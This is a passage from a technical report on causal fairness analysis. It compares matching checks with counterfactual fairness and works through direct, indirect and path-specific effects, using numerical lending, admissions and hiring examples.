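The true share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Being in the disadvantaged group might lower the band of 60 people in 100 and raise the band of 30, which would also produce rates of 70% and 40%. Then 90% of people would get a different answer. If being in the disadvantaged group never raises anyone's band, the share is exactly 30%, but the loan table is not enough to confirm that.

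The lender refuses 60 of every 100 disadvantaged applicants, and at least 30 of those 60 would have been in the high band if they had belonged to the advantaged group. So at least half of the refusals in the disadvantaged group depend on race, even though the lending process would pass any comparison within bands.

The Berkeley admissions have the same causal structure. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness again implies demographic parity. Men's and women's overall admission rates differ by almost ten percentage points, so the admissions fail the basic version of the test, even though comparing men and women within departments shows little difference.

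### A proof that the two requirements conflict

The loan example shows that a rule can pass one test and fail the other. In a simple model, no sensible rule can pass both. Replace the two bands with a numerical credit score, X, and suppose that membership of the disadvantaged group shifts everyone's score by the same amount, w:

X = wA + U

U is a background factor with the same distribution in both groups, and w is not zero. The lender gives an applicant with credit score x in group a the score h(x, a).

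A matching check requires people with the same credit score to get the same result:

h(x, 0) = h(x, 1)

For counterfactual fairness, take an advantaged applicant with credit score x. Their U is x, so in the disadvantaged group they would have had x + w. The requirement is

h(x, 0) = h(x + w, 1)

The matching condition also applies at x + w, where it gives h(x + w, 1) = h(x + w, 0). Combining the last two equations gives

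h(x, 0) = h(x + w, 0)

for every x. The lender's score must therefore repeat itself at intervals of w. If w is −50, an advantaged applicant with 600 must get the same result as one with 650, and one with 650 the same as one with 700. Now suppose the lender's score never falls as the credit score rises. The results for everyone between 600 and 650 must lie between two equal numbers, so they are all equal, and the same goes for every other interval. By the matching condition, disadvantaged applicants get that result too. The lender must treat everyone identically, whatever their credit score.

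The assumption that the score never falls is necessary. A lender that approved people according to the last digit of their credit score would pass both tests, because a shift of 50 points doesn't change the last digit. Kusner and colleagues state that in this kind of model any non-constant score based on X alone is unfair. With only two groups, the last-digit rule is an exception, though an impractical one.

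Suppose w is −50, so a disadvantaged applicant with a score of 640 would have had 690 in the other group. The lender can either use a cut-off of 660 for everyone or lower it to 610 for disadvantaged applicants.

| | 660 for everyone | 660 for A=0, 610 for A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicant with 640 | refusal | approval |
| Advantaged applicant with 640 | refusal | refusal |
| Advantaged applicant with 690 | approval | approval |
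| Matched difference at 640 | 0 | +1 |
| Same answer for the disadvantaged applicant in both worlds? | no | yes |

The common cut-off passes the matching check but is counterfactually unfair to every disadvantaged applicant with a score from 610 to 659. The separate cut-offs are counterfactually fair, but a matching check would indicate strong discrimination against the advantaged group. If the shift were so large that no two people from different groups had the same credit score, the conflict would disappear, but only because there would be no pairs to compare.

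The proof assumes that a person would have had the same U in either group, which Silva points out is a strong assumption. The equation could instead have a separate background factor for each group, and no experiment could distinguish the two versions. Suppose credit scores follow a bell curve in each group, with averages of 700 and 650 and a standard deviation of 100. If the two factors had a correlation of 0.5, the disadvantaged applicant with 640 would have had 695 on average in the other group, with a standard deviation of 87. The recorded data would look the same as before. The lender could no longer copy the result of the applicant's counterpart, because the applicant would not have a single counterpart. Any fixed rule based only on group and credit score would have to give everyone the same answer to be counterfactually fair.

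### Matching on the background factor

The conflict comes from matching on X. Matching on U would pair the disadvantaged applicant at 640 with the advantaged applicant at 690, which is the comparison counterfactual fairness calls for. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) reads Loftus and colleagues' interpretation as treating people as close if they share the same background factors and differ in group. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) requires the distance between a person and their counterfactual twin to be zero.

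In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use the running example of a model that predicts students' grades from coursework, with ability as the background factor and gender as the protected attribute. They prove that the model is counterfactually fair if and only if, among students of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution for each gender, not just the same average.

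The result needs three assumptions. Gender must not affect ability, it must be possible to calculate ability exactly from a student's coursework and gender, and the counterfactual must use a fresh draw of chance events, such as a noisy neighbour on the night of the homework. The last assumption matters for Smith and Jones because, if the choice of officer counts as a chance event, a fresh draw gives every applicant an even chance in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, and the lender passes.

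A matching check can establish counterfactual fairness if it compares whole distributions among people with the same U. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that the formula for U is known, but in practice an auditor would have to get it from a causal model, and most people who choose matching do so because they don't have one.

### The case for holding the feature fixed

Loftus and colleagues have a more basic objection to matching on affected features. If A affects X, no individual would keep the same X as A varied, so a comparison at the same X is between different people who "happen to coincide on X". They find it hard to see why anyone would want that comparison. If A does not affect X, the comparison makes sense, but a modeller can use X freely anyway.

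A matching check measures the direct effect, not counterfactual fairness, and a decision can be counterfactually fair even when there is a direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform one unit better than men on average, but the executive who sets salaries unconsciously pays women one unit less for the same performance. The two effects cancel, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, and the salaries are counterfactually fair. Matching employees on performance reveals the underpayment.

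The finding of fairness also depends on which equations are assumed. Plečko and Bareinboim write a second set of equations that has the same causal graph and generates the same data, but under which practically every employee's salary would have been different had their sex been different. The salaries are counterfactually unfair under this second set, even though the gap between men and women with the same performance is one unit under both.

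The executive's salaries cancel the effect of sex on performance, just as the car insurer's price cancels the effect of race on the taste for red cars. Cancelling seems right for the insurer, because a taste for red is not evidence of how someone drives, but wrong for the executive, because the company is supposed to pay for performance. Both decisions are counterfactually fair, but both would fail a matching check, because drivers with the same taste in colours pay different prices and employees with the same performance earn different salaries.

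## When does matching on a mediator measure the direct effect?

Matching employees on performance revealed the executive's bias because performance is a mediator. Comparing people with the same performance removes the effect of sex on salary through performance, leaving the direct effect, provided the matched employees are also alike in everything other than sex that influences the executive. The same reasoning applies to the lender and is easiest to follow for a single applicant.

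Suppose the lender has refused a disadvantaged applicant in the low credit band. The direct effect of race on her decision is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

She belongs to the disadvantaged group, so the band in her file is M(1) and the decision in her file is Y(1, M(1)). Only Y(0, M(1)) is missing. Her band is low, so this is Y(0, low), the decision she would get as an advantaged applicant in the low band. The auditor doesn't have to guess which band she would have had in the advantaged group. The total effect on her does depend on that band, because it compares her decision with Y(0, M(0)), and no file contains her M(0).

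### Filling in the missing decision

Advantaged applicants in the low band supply the missing term. The lender treated them as advantaged and saw a low band, so their recorded decisions are values of Y(0, low). They are different people, though, so the auditor also matches on the covariates C, such as age, and relies on averages. The matched difference among people with band m and covariates c is

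E[Y | A=1, M=m, C=c] − E[Y | A=0, M=m, C=c] = E[Y(1, m) | A=1, M=m, C=c] − E[Y(0, m) | A=0, M=m, C=c]

So far this only rewrites recorded decisions in the notation for hypothetical ones. The next step needs exchangeability given M and C:

E[Y(0, m) | A=0, M=m, C=c] = E[Y(0, m) | A=1, M=m, C=c]

In words, if the lender had treated its disadvantaged low-band applicants of a certain age as advantaged, it would have approved them as often as it approves advantaged low-band applicants of that age. Substituting the right-hand side gives

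E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | A=1, M=m, C=c]

which is the average direct effect among disadvantaged applicants with that band and age. Averaging over the bands and ages that disadvantaged applicants actually have gives the direct effect on the group:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | A=1]

An auditor who matches on C alone gets the average total effect on the group, if exchangeability holds given C. Matching on the band M as well gives the direct effect, if exchangeability holds given both C and M. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, if race were assigned at random, exchangeability would hold given C, but an unrecorded factor that influenced both the band and the decision could still bias the comparison within bands.

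### Overlap, closeness and other people's loans

Every combination of band and age that occurs among disadvantaged applicants must also occur among advantaged ones. The reverse isn't necessary if the aim is to measure the effect on the disadvantaged group. If the lender had no advantaged applicants in the low band, an auditor could match only the 40% of disadvantaged applicants who are in the high band. The resulting estimate, −0.1, would exclude the applicants the lender treats worst.

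Matches must also be close. With two credit bands, partners in the same band match exactly, but with a numerical credit score they may not. Suppose each extra point raises the chance of approval by 0.2 percentage points, and advantaged applicants have higher scores overall. A disadvantaged applicant's nearest partner will then tend to have a slightly higher score, because advantaged applicants are more numerous just above any given score than just below it. If the partners score 10 points higher on average, the matched difference includes 2 percentage points of apparent discrimination caused only by loose matching.

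Finally, one person's attribute must not affect another person's decision. With 100 applicants from each group, the lender makes 78 + 50 = 128 loans. If it approved disadvantaged applicants at the advantaged group's rates, it would make 144. A lender with money for only 128 would have to refuse some advantaged applicants it now approves, so that group's approval rates would fall. The matched difference would still be a reasonable estimate of what would change for one applicant among many, but it would not predict what would happen if the lender stopped discriminating altogether.

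### The loan table from both sides

Here is the calculation for 100 disadvantaged applicants.

| | High band | Low band | Both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Approvals | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Approvals at the advantaged group's rates | 36 | 30 | 66 |

The direct effect on disadvantaged applicants is 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16. The average of the matched differences, weighted by the share of disadvantaged applicants who fall in each band, is the same: 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.16.

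An auditor could also start with the advantaged applicants and match each one to a disadvantaged applicant. Of 100 advantaged applicants, 70 are in the high band and 30 in the low band. The lender approves 78 of them. At the disadvantaged group's rates, it would approve 56 in the high band and 9 in the low band, or 65 in total. The direct effect for the advantaged applicants is therefore 0.65 − 0.78 = −0.13, which equals 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.2).

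Both figures are correct, but they are direct effects on different people. They differ because the lender's penalty is twice as large in the low band, where disadvantaged applicants are more likely to be. They would be equal if the penalty were the same in both bands, or if both groups had the same share of people in each band.

Each direct effect leaves its own remainder of the 28-point gap.

| | Direct effect | Remainder | Sum |
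|---|---|---|---|
| Matching from the disadvantaged side | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Matching from the advantaged side | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.28 |

The remainders are the reduction in approval from being in the high band less often. They differ because the high band raises the chance of approval more for disadvantaged applicants, from 0.3 to 0.8, than for advantaged applicants, from 0.5 to 0.9. The groups' shares in the high band differ by 0.3, so the reduction is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 at the advantaged group's rates and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 at the disadvantaged group's. An analyst has to add each direct effect to its own remainder, because a direct effect of −0.13 and a remainder of −0.12 add up to only −0.25, short of the total of −0.28.

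The choice of side could matter in court. The direct effect is 57% of the gap from the disadvantaged side and 46% from the advantaged side, so opposing lawyers could disagree about whether most of the gap is direct discrimination. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a lender treats the groups equally in the high band but has a 20-point penalty for disadvantaged applicants in the low band, where it puts 60% of them and only 5% of advantaged applicants. The direct effect would be −0.12 from the disadvantaged side and −0.01 from the advantaged side. For a complaint by disadvantaged applicants, matching from their side seems right because it describes what happened to them.

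### Natural and controlled direct effects

Both −0.16 and −0.13 are natural direct effects, because each applicant keeps the band they would naturally have. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl later adopted their definition but called the effect natural. The paper's example is the part of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks that doesn't go through high blood pressure. *Causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Ogburn and colleagues, 2023) describes both ways of splitting the total effect. In its terms, −0.13 is the pure direct effect and −0.15 is the total indirect effect.

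Pearl showed how to calculate the average of a mixed term such as Y(1, M(0)) from recorded data, using what he called the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A=1, M=m, C=c] × P(M=m | A=0, C=c) × P(C=c)

It averages the disadvantaged group's approval rates across bands, weighting each band by the share of the advantaged group in it. In the loan table, where everyone has the same C, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Subtracting the advantaged group's actual approval rate of 0.78 gives −0.13, the same result as matching from the advantaged side.

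Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) use the formula in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* to study a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports a caseworker should follow up. They regard a direct effect of race on that decision as clearly impermissible, though an effect through features that predict abuse may be acceptable. To calculate the direct effect, they take the difference between the groups at each value of the mediators and covariates, then average these differences. This average is a matched difference, with weights that depend on the reference group's distribution of mediators.

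The mediation formula averages over the covariate distribution of the whole population, P(C=c), whereas matching from one side averages over that of the group it starts from. If disadvantaged applicants are younger on average and the lender's penalty depends on age, the two calculations will differ even if they use the same bands.

The controlled direct effect fixes the band at one level for everyone. If exchangeability holds in both directions, the lender's controlled direct effect is −0.1 in the high band and −0.2 in the low band, the same as the matched differences before averaging. *Network Mendelian randomization*, a paper about using genetic data to study causal pathways, notes that researchers can estimate a controlled effect by experiment when they can manipulate the attribute and the mediator separately.

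Manipulating the mediator can be hard to define. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (Lok, 2015) quotes an example from medicine: there are many ways to give someone a body mass index of 25, and each may affect their health differently. The lender could likewise put an applicant in the high band by waiting for them to repay debts, correcting an error in their record or changing the entry. Matching from the disadvantaged side avoids this difficulty, because every disadvantaged applicant keeps the band they have.

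Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect also doesn't generally give the indirect effect. Suppose race did not affect the band, half of each group were in the high band, and the lender kept its present approval rates. The whole gap would then be direct and equal to 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.15. Subtracting the controlled effect in the high band, −0.10, would leave −0.05, even though race would have no effect through the band.

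### Effects on one group and on everyone

Measuring the direct effect on the whole population requires stronger assumptions than measuring the effect on disadvantaged applicants. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions. The first three are that the covariates C account for every common cause of the attribute and the decision, the mediator and the decision, and the attribute and the mediator. The fourth, cross-world independence, concerns two hypothetical worlds at once.

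An unrecorded cause shared by race and the credit band does not bias the estimate of the direct effect on disadvantaged applicants. Suppose a family's home region is associated with its race and affects its credit history, but the lender ignores region when making decisions. Matched applicants may then come from different regions, but the comparison within a band is still valid and the direct effect is still −0.16. The remaining −0.12, however, would combine the effects of race and region on the band, so an auditor could no longer call all of it an effect of race.

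The population effect that corresponds to −0.16 requires the average of Y(0, M(1)) over everybody, but researchers cannot observe M(1) for the advantaged applicants. The usual solution is to assume cross-world independence, which means that, among people with the same C, the band someone would have in the disadvantaged group is unrelated to the decision they would get as an advantaged applicant in a given band. In symbols, Y(0, m) is independent of M(1) given C. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows that, under this assumption, the joint probability P(Y(0, m) = 1 and M(1) = m) is the product of two probabilities that researchers could get from separate experiments.

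Suppose researchers could run those experiments on the loan applicants. In one, they set everyone's race to the advantaged group and everyone's band to high or low, and find approval rates of 0.9 and 0.5. In the other, they set everyone's race to the disadvantaged group and find that 40% reach the high band. With cross-world independence, the average of Y(0, M(1)) is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66. Without it, all that follows from the experiments is:

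- The share of people who would reach the high band as disadvantaged applicants, and whom the lender would approve as advantaged applicants in that band, is between 0.3 and 0.4.
- The share who would end up in the low band as disadvantaged applicants, and whom the lender would approve as advantaged applicants in that band, is between 0.1 and 0.5.

The average of Y(0, M(1)) could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The average of Y(1) is 0.50, so the direct effect could be anything from a 10-point benefit to a 40-point penalty. Even perfect experiments could not determine the direction of discrimination. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes bounds as the alternative to assuming cross-world independence, and credits Robins and Thomas Richardson with deriving them for the natural direct effect in 2010.

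Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call the assumption hard to verify and hard to justify from background knowledge. They also show that it can fail even if the attribute affects no other variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the loan example, such a failure would require a trait that lifts only disadvantaged people into the high band and that the lender rewards only in advantaged applicants. That combination is odd, but neither experiment would rule it out.

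For disadvantaged applicants alone, M(1) is the band on record, so the auditor doesn't need a separate assumption about two hypothetical worlds. The auditor relies instead on exchangeability given M and C, which connects one hypothetical decision to recorded facts and has to hold only for people whose bands are in the files. The odd trait would still bias the comparison, because disadvantaged applicants in the high band would have it more often than their advantaged partners.

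In some settings an experimenter could check this. Pearl's objection, that the same people would have to go through both conditions, applies to an attribute that cannot be split. If the lender knows race only as an entry on a form, an experimenter could wait until the credit band is final and then change the entry. The applicant's actual race would still have shaped the band, but the lender would respond to the new entry. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* calls effects of this kind separable effects and notes that they require assumptions about only one world at a time.

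An analyst can also avoid the cross-world assumption by imagining that each person is given a band at random, with a 40% chance of the high one, instead of the band they would have had in the disadvantaged group. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* notes that cross-world independence is then unnecessary. The result for the lender is still 0.66, but it answers a different question. It describes what would happen if bands were assigned by lottery, not what would happen if each person had their own band.

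### When a model makes the decision

All of this is for decisions whose inputs may be partly unknown. Suppose the lender replaces its officers with a model that gives each applicant a probability of approval:

Ŷ = 0.9 − 0.4L − 0.1A − 0.1AL

Here L is 1 for the low band and 0 for the high band. The formula reproduces the approval rates in the loan table. A disadvantaged applicant in the low band gets a score of 0.3. Changing A to 0 and keeping L fixed gives 0.5, so the direct effect on her score is exactly −0.2. For a disadvantaged applicant in the high band it is exactly −0.1, and the average over the disadvantaged group is −0.16.

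The auditor has not compared her with anyone, so the calculation doesn't require exchangeability, overlap or close matches. It would work even if no advantaged applicant had ever been in the low band. The auditor also doesn't need to know how race or anything else affects credit bands, because the calculation uses only the equation for Ŷ, which the lender wrote. Matching would at best reproduce the same number with added error. The total effect of race on the score can't be calculated from this equation alone, because it also depends on the band the applicant would have had in the other group.

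If race is not an input to the model, its direct effect on the score is zero, and the auditor can confirm this by reading the formula. The other inputs may still produce a gap between the groups. If the model uses both band and postcode, matching on band alone will usually find such a gap, but it comes through postcode, which is a second mediator if race affects where people live.

Running the model with A changed requires access to the model, and it tests only the model's own output. If loan officers can override the score, the final decision depends on whatever they noticed, and no formula for that exists. Plečko and Bareinboim write that a complete set of equations for such decisions would require reading decision-makers' minds or having access to companies' internal systems. Matching is useful here because it needs only the records.

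### Direct effects from the population down to the individual

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim start from a causal graph they call the standard fairness model. In this report's notation, its variables are the protected attribute A, covariates C that may be associated with A but are not caused by it, mediators M, and the decision Y. An analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows among the covariates or among the mediators, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that those arrows don't change the direct effect on a population, a group or people with given covariates. The model assumes that the mediators and the decision have no hidden common causes.

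They then define the direct effect at five levels, from the whole population down to one person, and do the same for indirect effects. If there is no direct discrimination, the direct effect is zero at every level, so a nonzero value at any level is evidence of direct discrimination. A zero is less informative at the broader levels, because effects on different people can cancel.

| Level | Average over | Can data and the causal graph determine it? |
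|---|---|---|
| Population | everyone | yes |
| Group | members of one group | yes |
| Covariates | people with the same C | yes |
| Mediators or decision | people with the same M or Y as well | not in general |
| Individual | one person | no |

Their example is a startup that hires on sex, age and whether the candidate has a PhD. Younger men have a 20-point better chance than younger women, and older women have a 20-point better chance than older men. Half the candidates are younger, so the direct effect on the whole population is zero. But female candidates are younger on average, so treating them as men would raise their hiring rate by three to four points. Male candidates are older on average and would gain the same amount if treated as women. An auditor who matched on age and looked at each age group separately would find the full 20-point differences, while one who reported a single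 average might find nothing.

The matched difference from the disadvantaged side, −0.16, is a direct effect at the group level. The differences within bands, −0.1 and −0.2, are two levels further down, where people also share a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim state that data generally can't determine effects at that level. This holds for a group that mixes both sexes or races, because the recorded mediator is M(1) for some people and M(0) for others. But the derivation for the refused applicant shows that disadvantaged applicants whose own band stays fixed are an exception. Their recorded band is the right one, and under the standard fairness model the matched difference is the effect.

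These narrower effects can change how a case looks. In another of their examples, a company gives men a 10-point advantage unless they are very highly educated. The direct effect against women is 9.2 points overall and zero among very highly educated candidates. The company defends itself by saying it mainly cares about highly educated candidates.

Matching can't settle whether race decided one plaintiff's refusal, but it can narrow the possibilities. Of 100 disadvantaged applicants, 60 are in the low band. The lender refuses 42 of those 60 and would approve 30 of the 60 if it treated them as advantaged. Race decided 12 of the low-band refusals if those 30 include all 18 applicants the lender now approves, and 30 if they include none of the 18. In the high band, race decided between 4 and all 8 of the refusals. In total, race decided between 16 and 38 of the 50 refusals. The count is exactly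 16 if treating someone as advantaged never turns an approval into a refusal, which seems likely for a lender with an ordinary bias but would not hold for Smith and Jones.

By contrast, an auditor who can run the model can compute the effect on each individual's score exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim's result concerns what one can determine from data and a causal graph alone, but this auditor also has the equation for the score.

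### Where individual fairness fits

Individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' condition that similar people must have similar chances, can rule out a direct effect. Suppose the distance between people depends on C and M but not on A. Two applicants of the same age and band are then at distance zero, whichever groups they belong to, and the lender must give them the same chance of approval. So every matched difference must be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, this rules out a direct effect on people of any given age, on either group and on the population as a whole. A lender with no direct effect can still violate individual fairness, which also limits how differently the lender may treat people in different bands.

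Whether matching on a mediator measures the direct effect depends on the causal model. In one example, two companies each score job candidates, and an aptitude test is the only recorded feature besides sex. At company A, being of one sex directly raises the score by one unit, but an unrecorded factor associated with sex lowers it by one unit. Candidates with the same test result get the same score on average, so individual fairness holds despite direct discrimination. At company B, sex has no direct effect. An unrecorded factor associated with sex raises one sex's test results by one unit, and interview preparation raises both the test result and the job score. Among candidates with the same test result, those of that sex have prepared less, so their job scores are one unit lower on average. Individual fairness therefore fails even though the company does not discriminate directly.

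Even where individual fairness rules out a direct effect, it does not rule out indirect effects. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a firm that hires accountants based only on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, older candidates do better than younger ones, and female candidates are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two influences cancel, so men and women have the same distribution of test results and the same hiring rate. The firm therefore satisfies demographic parity, and it satisfies individual fairness with a distance based on test results. Women's better performance raises their hiring rate by 14 percentage points, and their younger age lowers it by 14. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that this may be acceptable if women leave by choice, but is arguably unfair if adverse conditions drive them out. Comparing candidates with the same test result shows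 no difference in hiring in either case.

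## Which variables should be matched when there are several mediators?

The accountants' firm used one mediator, a test. Most employers and lenders use several, and people may accept the effect of sex or race through one but object to its effect through another. Call the acceptable mediator W and the objectionable one M1. The auditor wants to estimate the disallowed effect, which is the path-specific effect along the routes judged unacceptable. Which variables to match on depends on which mediator affects the other and whether the route through both is acceptable. The calculations below assume no hidden common causes, because an unrecorded factor that affects both W and M1 would bias even the simplest calculation.

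### Department choice before funding

In the version of the Berkeley admissions that includes funding, sex affects both the choice of department (W) and funding (M1), and department affects funding. Four paths lead from sex to the decision:

- A → Y
- A → M1 → Y
- A → W → Y
- A → W → M1 → Y

The last two run through the choice of department, which counts as the applicant's own. The first two make up the disallowed effect. For a woman it is

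Y(1) − Y(0, M1(0, W(1)), W(1))

The second term is the nested counterfactual of Loftus and colleagues, in which she keeps her department while her sex and funding change.

Men who applied to that department supply the missing decision. The university treated them as men, and they received whatever funding men in that department receive. If exchangeability holds given W and C, the matched difference

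E[Y | A=1, W=w, C=c] − E[Y | A=0, W=w, C=c]

is therefore the average disallowed effect among women with that department and those covariates. This is the argument that gave the lender's direct effect, with department in place of credit band. The auditor doesn't even need a record of funding, because funding is one of the things that happen to applicants after they choose a department.

Suppose there are two departments. The large one admits 80% of funded applicants and 50% of unfunded ones, regardless of sex. The small one admits 50% of funded applicants and 20% of unfunded ones.

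| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to the large department | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share with funding, large department | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share with funding, small department | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Admission rate, large department | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Admission rate, small department | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Matching on department gives an effect of −0.06 in the large department and −0.09 in the small one. Weighted by the share of women who apply to each, the disallowed effect is 0.4 × (−0.06) + 0.6 × (−0.09) = −0.078. Matching on more variables is not always safer. An auditor who also matches on funding gets exactly zero, because all the unfairness in this example comes through funding.

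The same reasoning applies when officials decide in stages. In the child welfare example, the hotline first decides whether a family gets a visit, and the agency may later separate the child from the family. Nabi and colleagues suggest that the direct effect of race on separation and its effect through the hotline's decision are both impermissible. On that view, the auditor should match families on the features that predict abuse but not on the hotline's decision, because comparing only families that received a visit would hide any bias in which families were visited.

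A modeller can also build a score on which sex has no disallowed effect. Loftus and colleagues suggest calculating the funding each applicant would have had as a woman and as a man, in the department they actually chose, and giving the model both figures. Suppose a woman has 12,000 in funding and would have had 15,000 as a man. Her male counterpart has 15,000 and would have had 12,000 as a woman. The model receives the same pair of numbers for both, so they get the same score. The model still uses information about funding, but the modeller needs a trustworthy equation for how sex affects funding.

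### Career breaks before a strength test

The order of the mediators can also be reversed. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, describe a construction firm that considers how many children an applicant has and the result of a physical strength test. They think it wrong for the firm to hold an applicant's sex or children against them, but reasonable to require strength. In a numerical version of this example, M1 is a career break to raise children, W is passing the test, and the firm hires nobody who fails.

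| | Men (A=0) | Women (A=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a career break | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pass rate without a break | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pass rate with a break | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hiring rate after a pass, without a break | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hiring rate after a pass, with a break | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overall hiring rate | 0.612 | 0.324 |

Suppose that only the path A → W → Y is acceptable. A woman who fails because a career break kept her away from physical work has then suffered a disallowed effect, through A → M1 → W → Y. To separate the two kinds of effect, the auditor needs the average of

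Y(0, M1(0), W(1, M1(0)))

This is the decision for someone whom the firm treats as a man, who has the career history they would have had as a man, and who performs on the test as they would as a woman with that history. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give the formula for it:

Σ_m Σ_w E[Y | A=0, M1=m, W=w] × P(W=w | A=1, M1=m) × P(M1=m | A=0)

The auditor sorts people into strata by career break and test result, then takes a weighted average of the men's hiring rates across the strata. The weights combine the shares of men with and without a break with women's pass rates for each break status, so they match neither group's own distribution. In the example, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.522. The acceptable effect is 0.522 − 0.612 = −0.090, and the disallowed effect is 0.324 − 0.522 = −0.198.

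No single round of matching gives that second figure.

| Matched variables | Average matched difference |
|---|---|
| None | −0.288 |
| Career break | −0.090 |
| Test result | −0.021 |
| Both | 0 |

Matching on the test result finds only about a tenth of the disallowed effect, even though the test is the acceptable mediator. Most of the effect occurs because career breaks make women fail the test, and comparing people with the same result leaves this out. The women who pass are also unusual, since 73% of them have no career break, compared with 40% of all women. That is close to the 81% among men who pass.

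Matching twice and subtracting can separate the acceptable effect from the rest of the gap. Matching on career break measures the paths that avoid it, A → Y and A → W → Y. Matching on both variables measures A → Y alone. The difference between the two results, −0.090 − 0 = −0.090, is the acceptable effect, and subtracting it from the total gap leaves −0.198. This method uses women's own career histories as the baseline, while the formula uses men's. Both give the same result here because women's lower pass rates reduce their outcome by 9 points with or without a break, but the results can differ in other cases. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) likewise keeps M1 at the value it takes under A=1.

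The formula also relies on a form of cross-world independence. Chiappa and Gillam require W(1, m) to be independent of the pair Y(0, m, w) and M1(0). This means that how someone would do on the test as a woman with a given career history must give no information about whether they would have taken a break as a man, or about how the firm would have treated them as a man. Under that assumption, the probability of the combined event splits into three factors, and if there are no hidden common causes, the auditor can calculate each factor from the files.

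Nabi and Shpitser use the same counterfactual, but they describe its difference from the baseline as the effect to minimise. That difference includes only the effect through the strength test, a path they consider reasonable. The effect to minimise is instead the rest of the total effect.

### The recanting witness

The firm might reply that the job needs strong workers, and that it doesn't matter why an applicant is weak. On this view A → M1 → W → Y is acceptable too, and the disallowed effect includes only A → Y and A → M1 → Y. This change makes the disallowed effect impossible to measure from the files.

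The auditor now needs Y(0, M1(0), W(1, M1(1))). The firm must react to the career history the woman would have had as a man, while her test result reflects the history she has as a woman, so M1 has to take two values at once. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) worked out when this problem arises, and a variable that causes it is called a recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out the three conditions for a recanting witness: a counted path leads from the attribute to the variable, a counted path leads from the variable to the outcome, and an uncounted path also leads from the variable to the outcome. Career breaks (M1) meet all three, because M1 → Y counts and M1 → W → Y does not. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), in a causal graph whose variables have independent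 background factors, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

Papers do not all use the term "recanting witness" in the same way. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) calls M1 a recanting witness when the aim is to measure A → W → Y alone, which is possible. In that setting, M1 would be a recanting witness only if the aim were to measure the whole effect through W.

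The reason for the failure is visible in the formula. Following *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, the average the auditor needs is the sum, over m, m′ and w, of

E[Y | A=0, M1=m, W=w] × P(W=w | A=1, M1=m′) × P(M1(0)=m and M1(1)=m′)

The last factor is the share of people who would have career history m as men and m′ as women. No one lives both lives, so no file contains it. Two populations can agree with every figure in the construction table and still differ in this respect:

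| Would take a career break | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Neither as a man nor as a woman | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only as a woman | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only as a man | 0 | 0.3 |
| Either way | 0.3 | 0 |
| Disallowed effect | −0.036 | +0.072 |

In both populations, 30% of people would take a break as men and 60% as women. Yet because of how the firm reacts to career breaks, women lose 3.6 points in the first population and gain 7.2 in the second. The second population is far-fetched, but it is consistent with the firm's records. An experiment wouldn't settle the matter either. A researcher who edited the CVs after the test could learn exactly how the firm responds to a break, but not which of the women would have taken one as men.

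### How wrong can matching be?

A set of simple equations shows what happens to an auditor who matches anyway:

M1 = −A + U1

W = −A + M1 + U2

Y = M1 + W + U3

The background factors U1, U2 and U3 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Being in the disadvantaged group lowers M1 by 1, which directly lowers Y by 1, so the disallowed effect is −1 for everyone. The effect through W is −2 and is acceptable.

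Matching on W gives 0. For men with W = 0, U1 and U2 add up to 0, so U1 and M1 are both 0 on average. Women's W is −2 + U1 + U2, so for women with W = 0, U1 and U2 add up to 2. Their U1 is 1 on average, which brings their average M1 back to 0. Women who reach the same W as men had to have better background factors, and this advantage exactly offsets the harm in the comparison. Matching on both W and M1 also gives 0, because it blocks the path in question.

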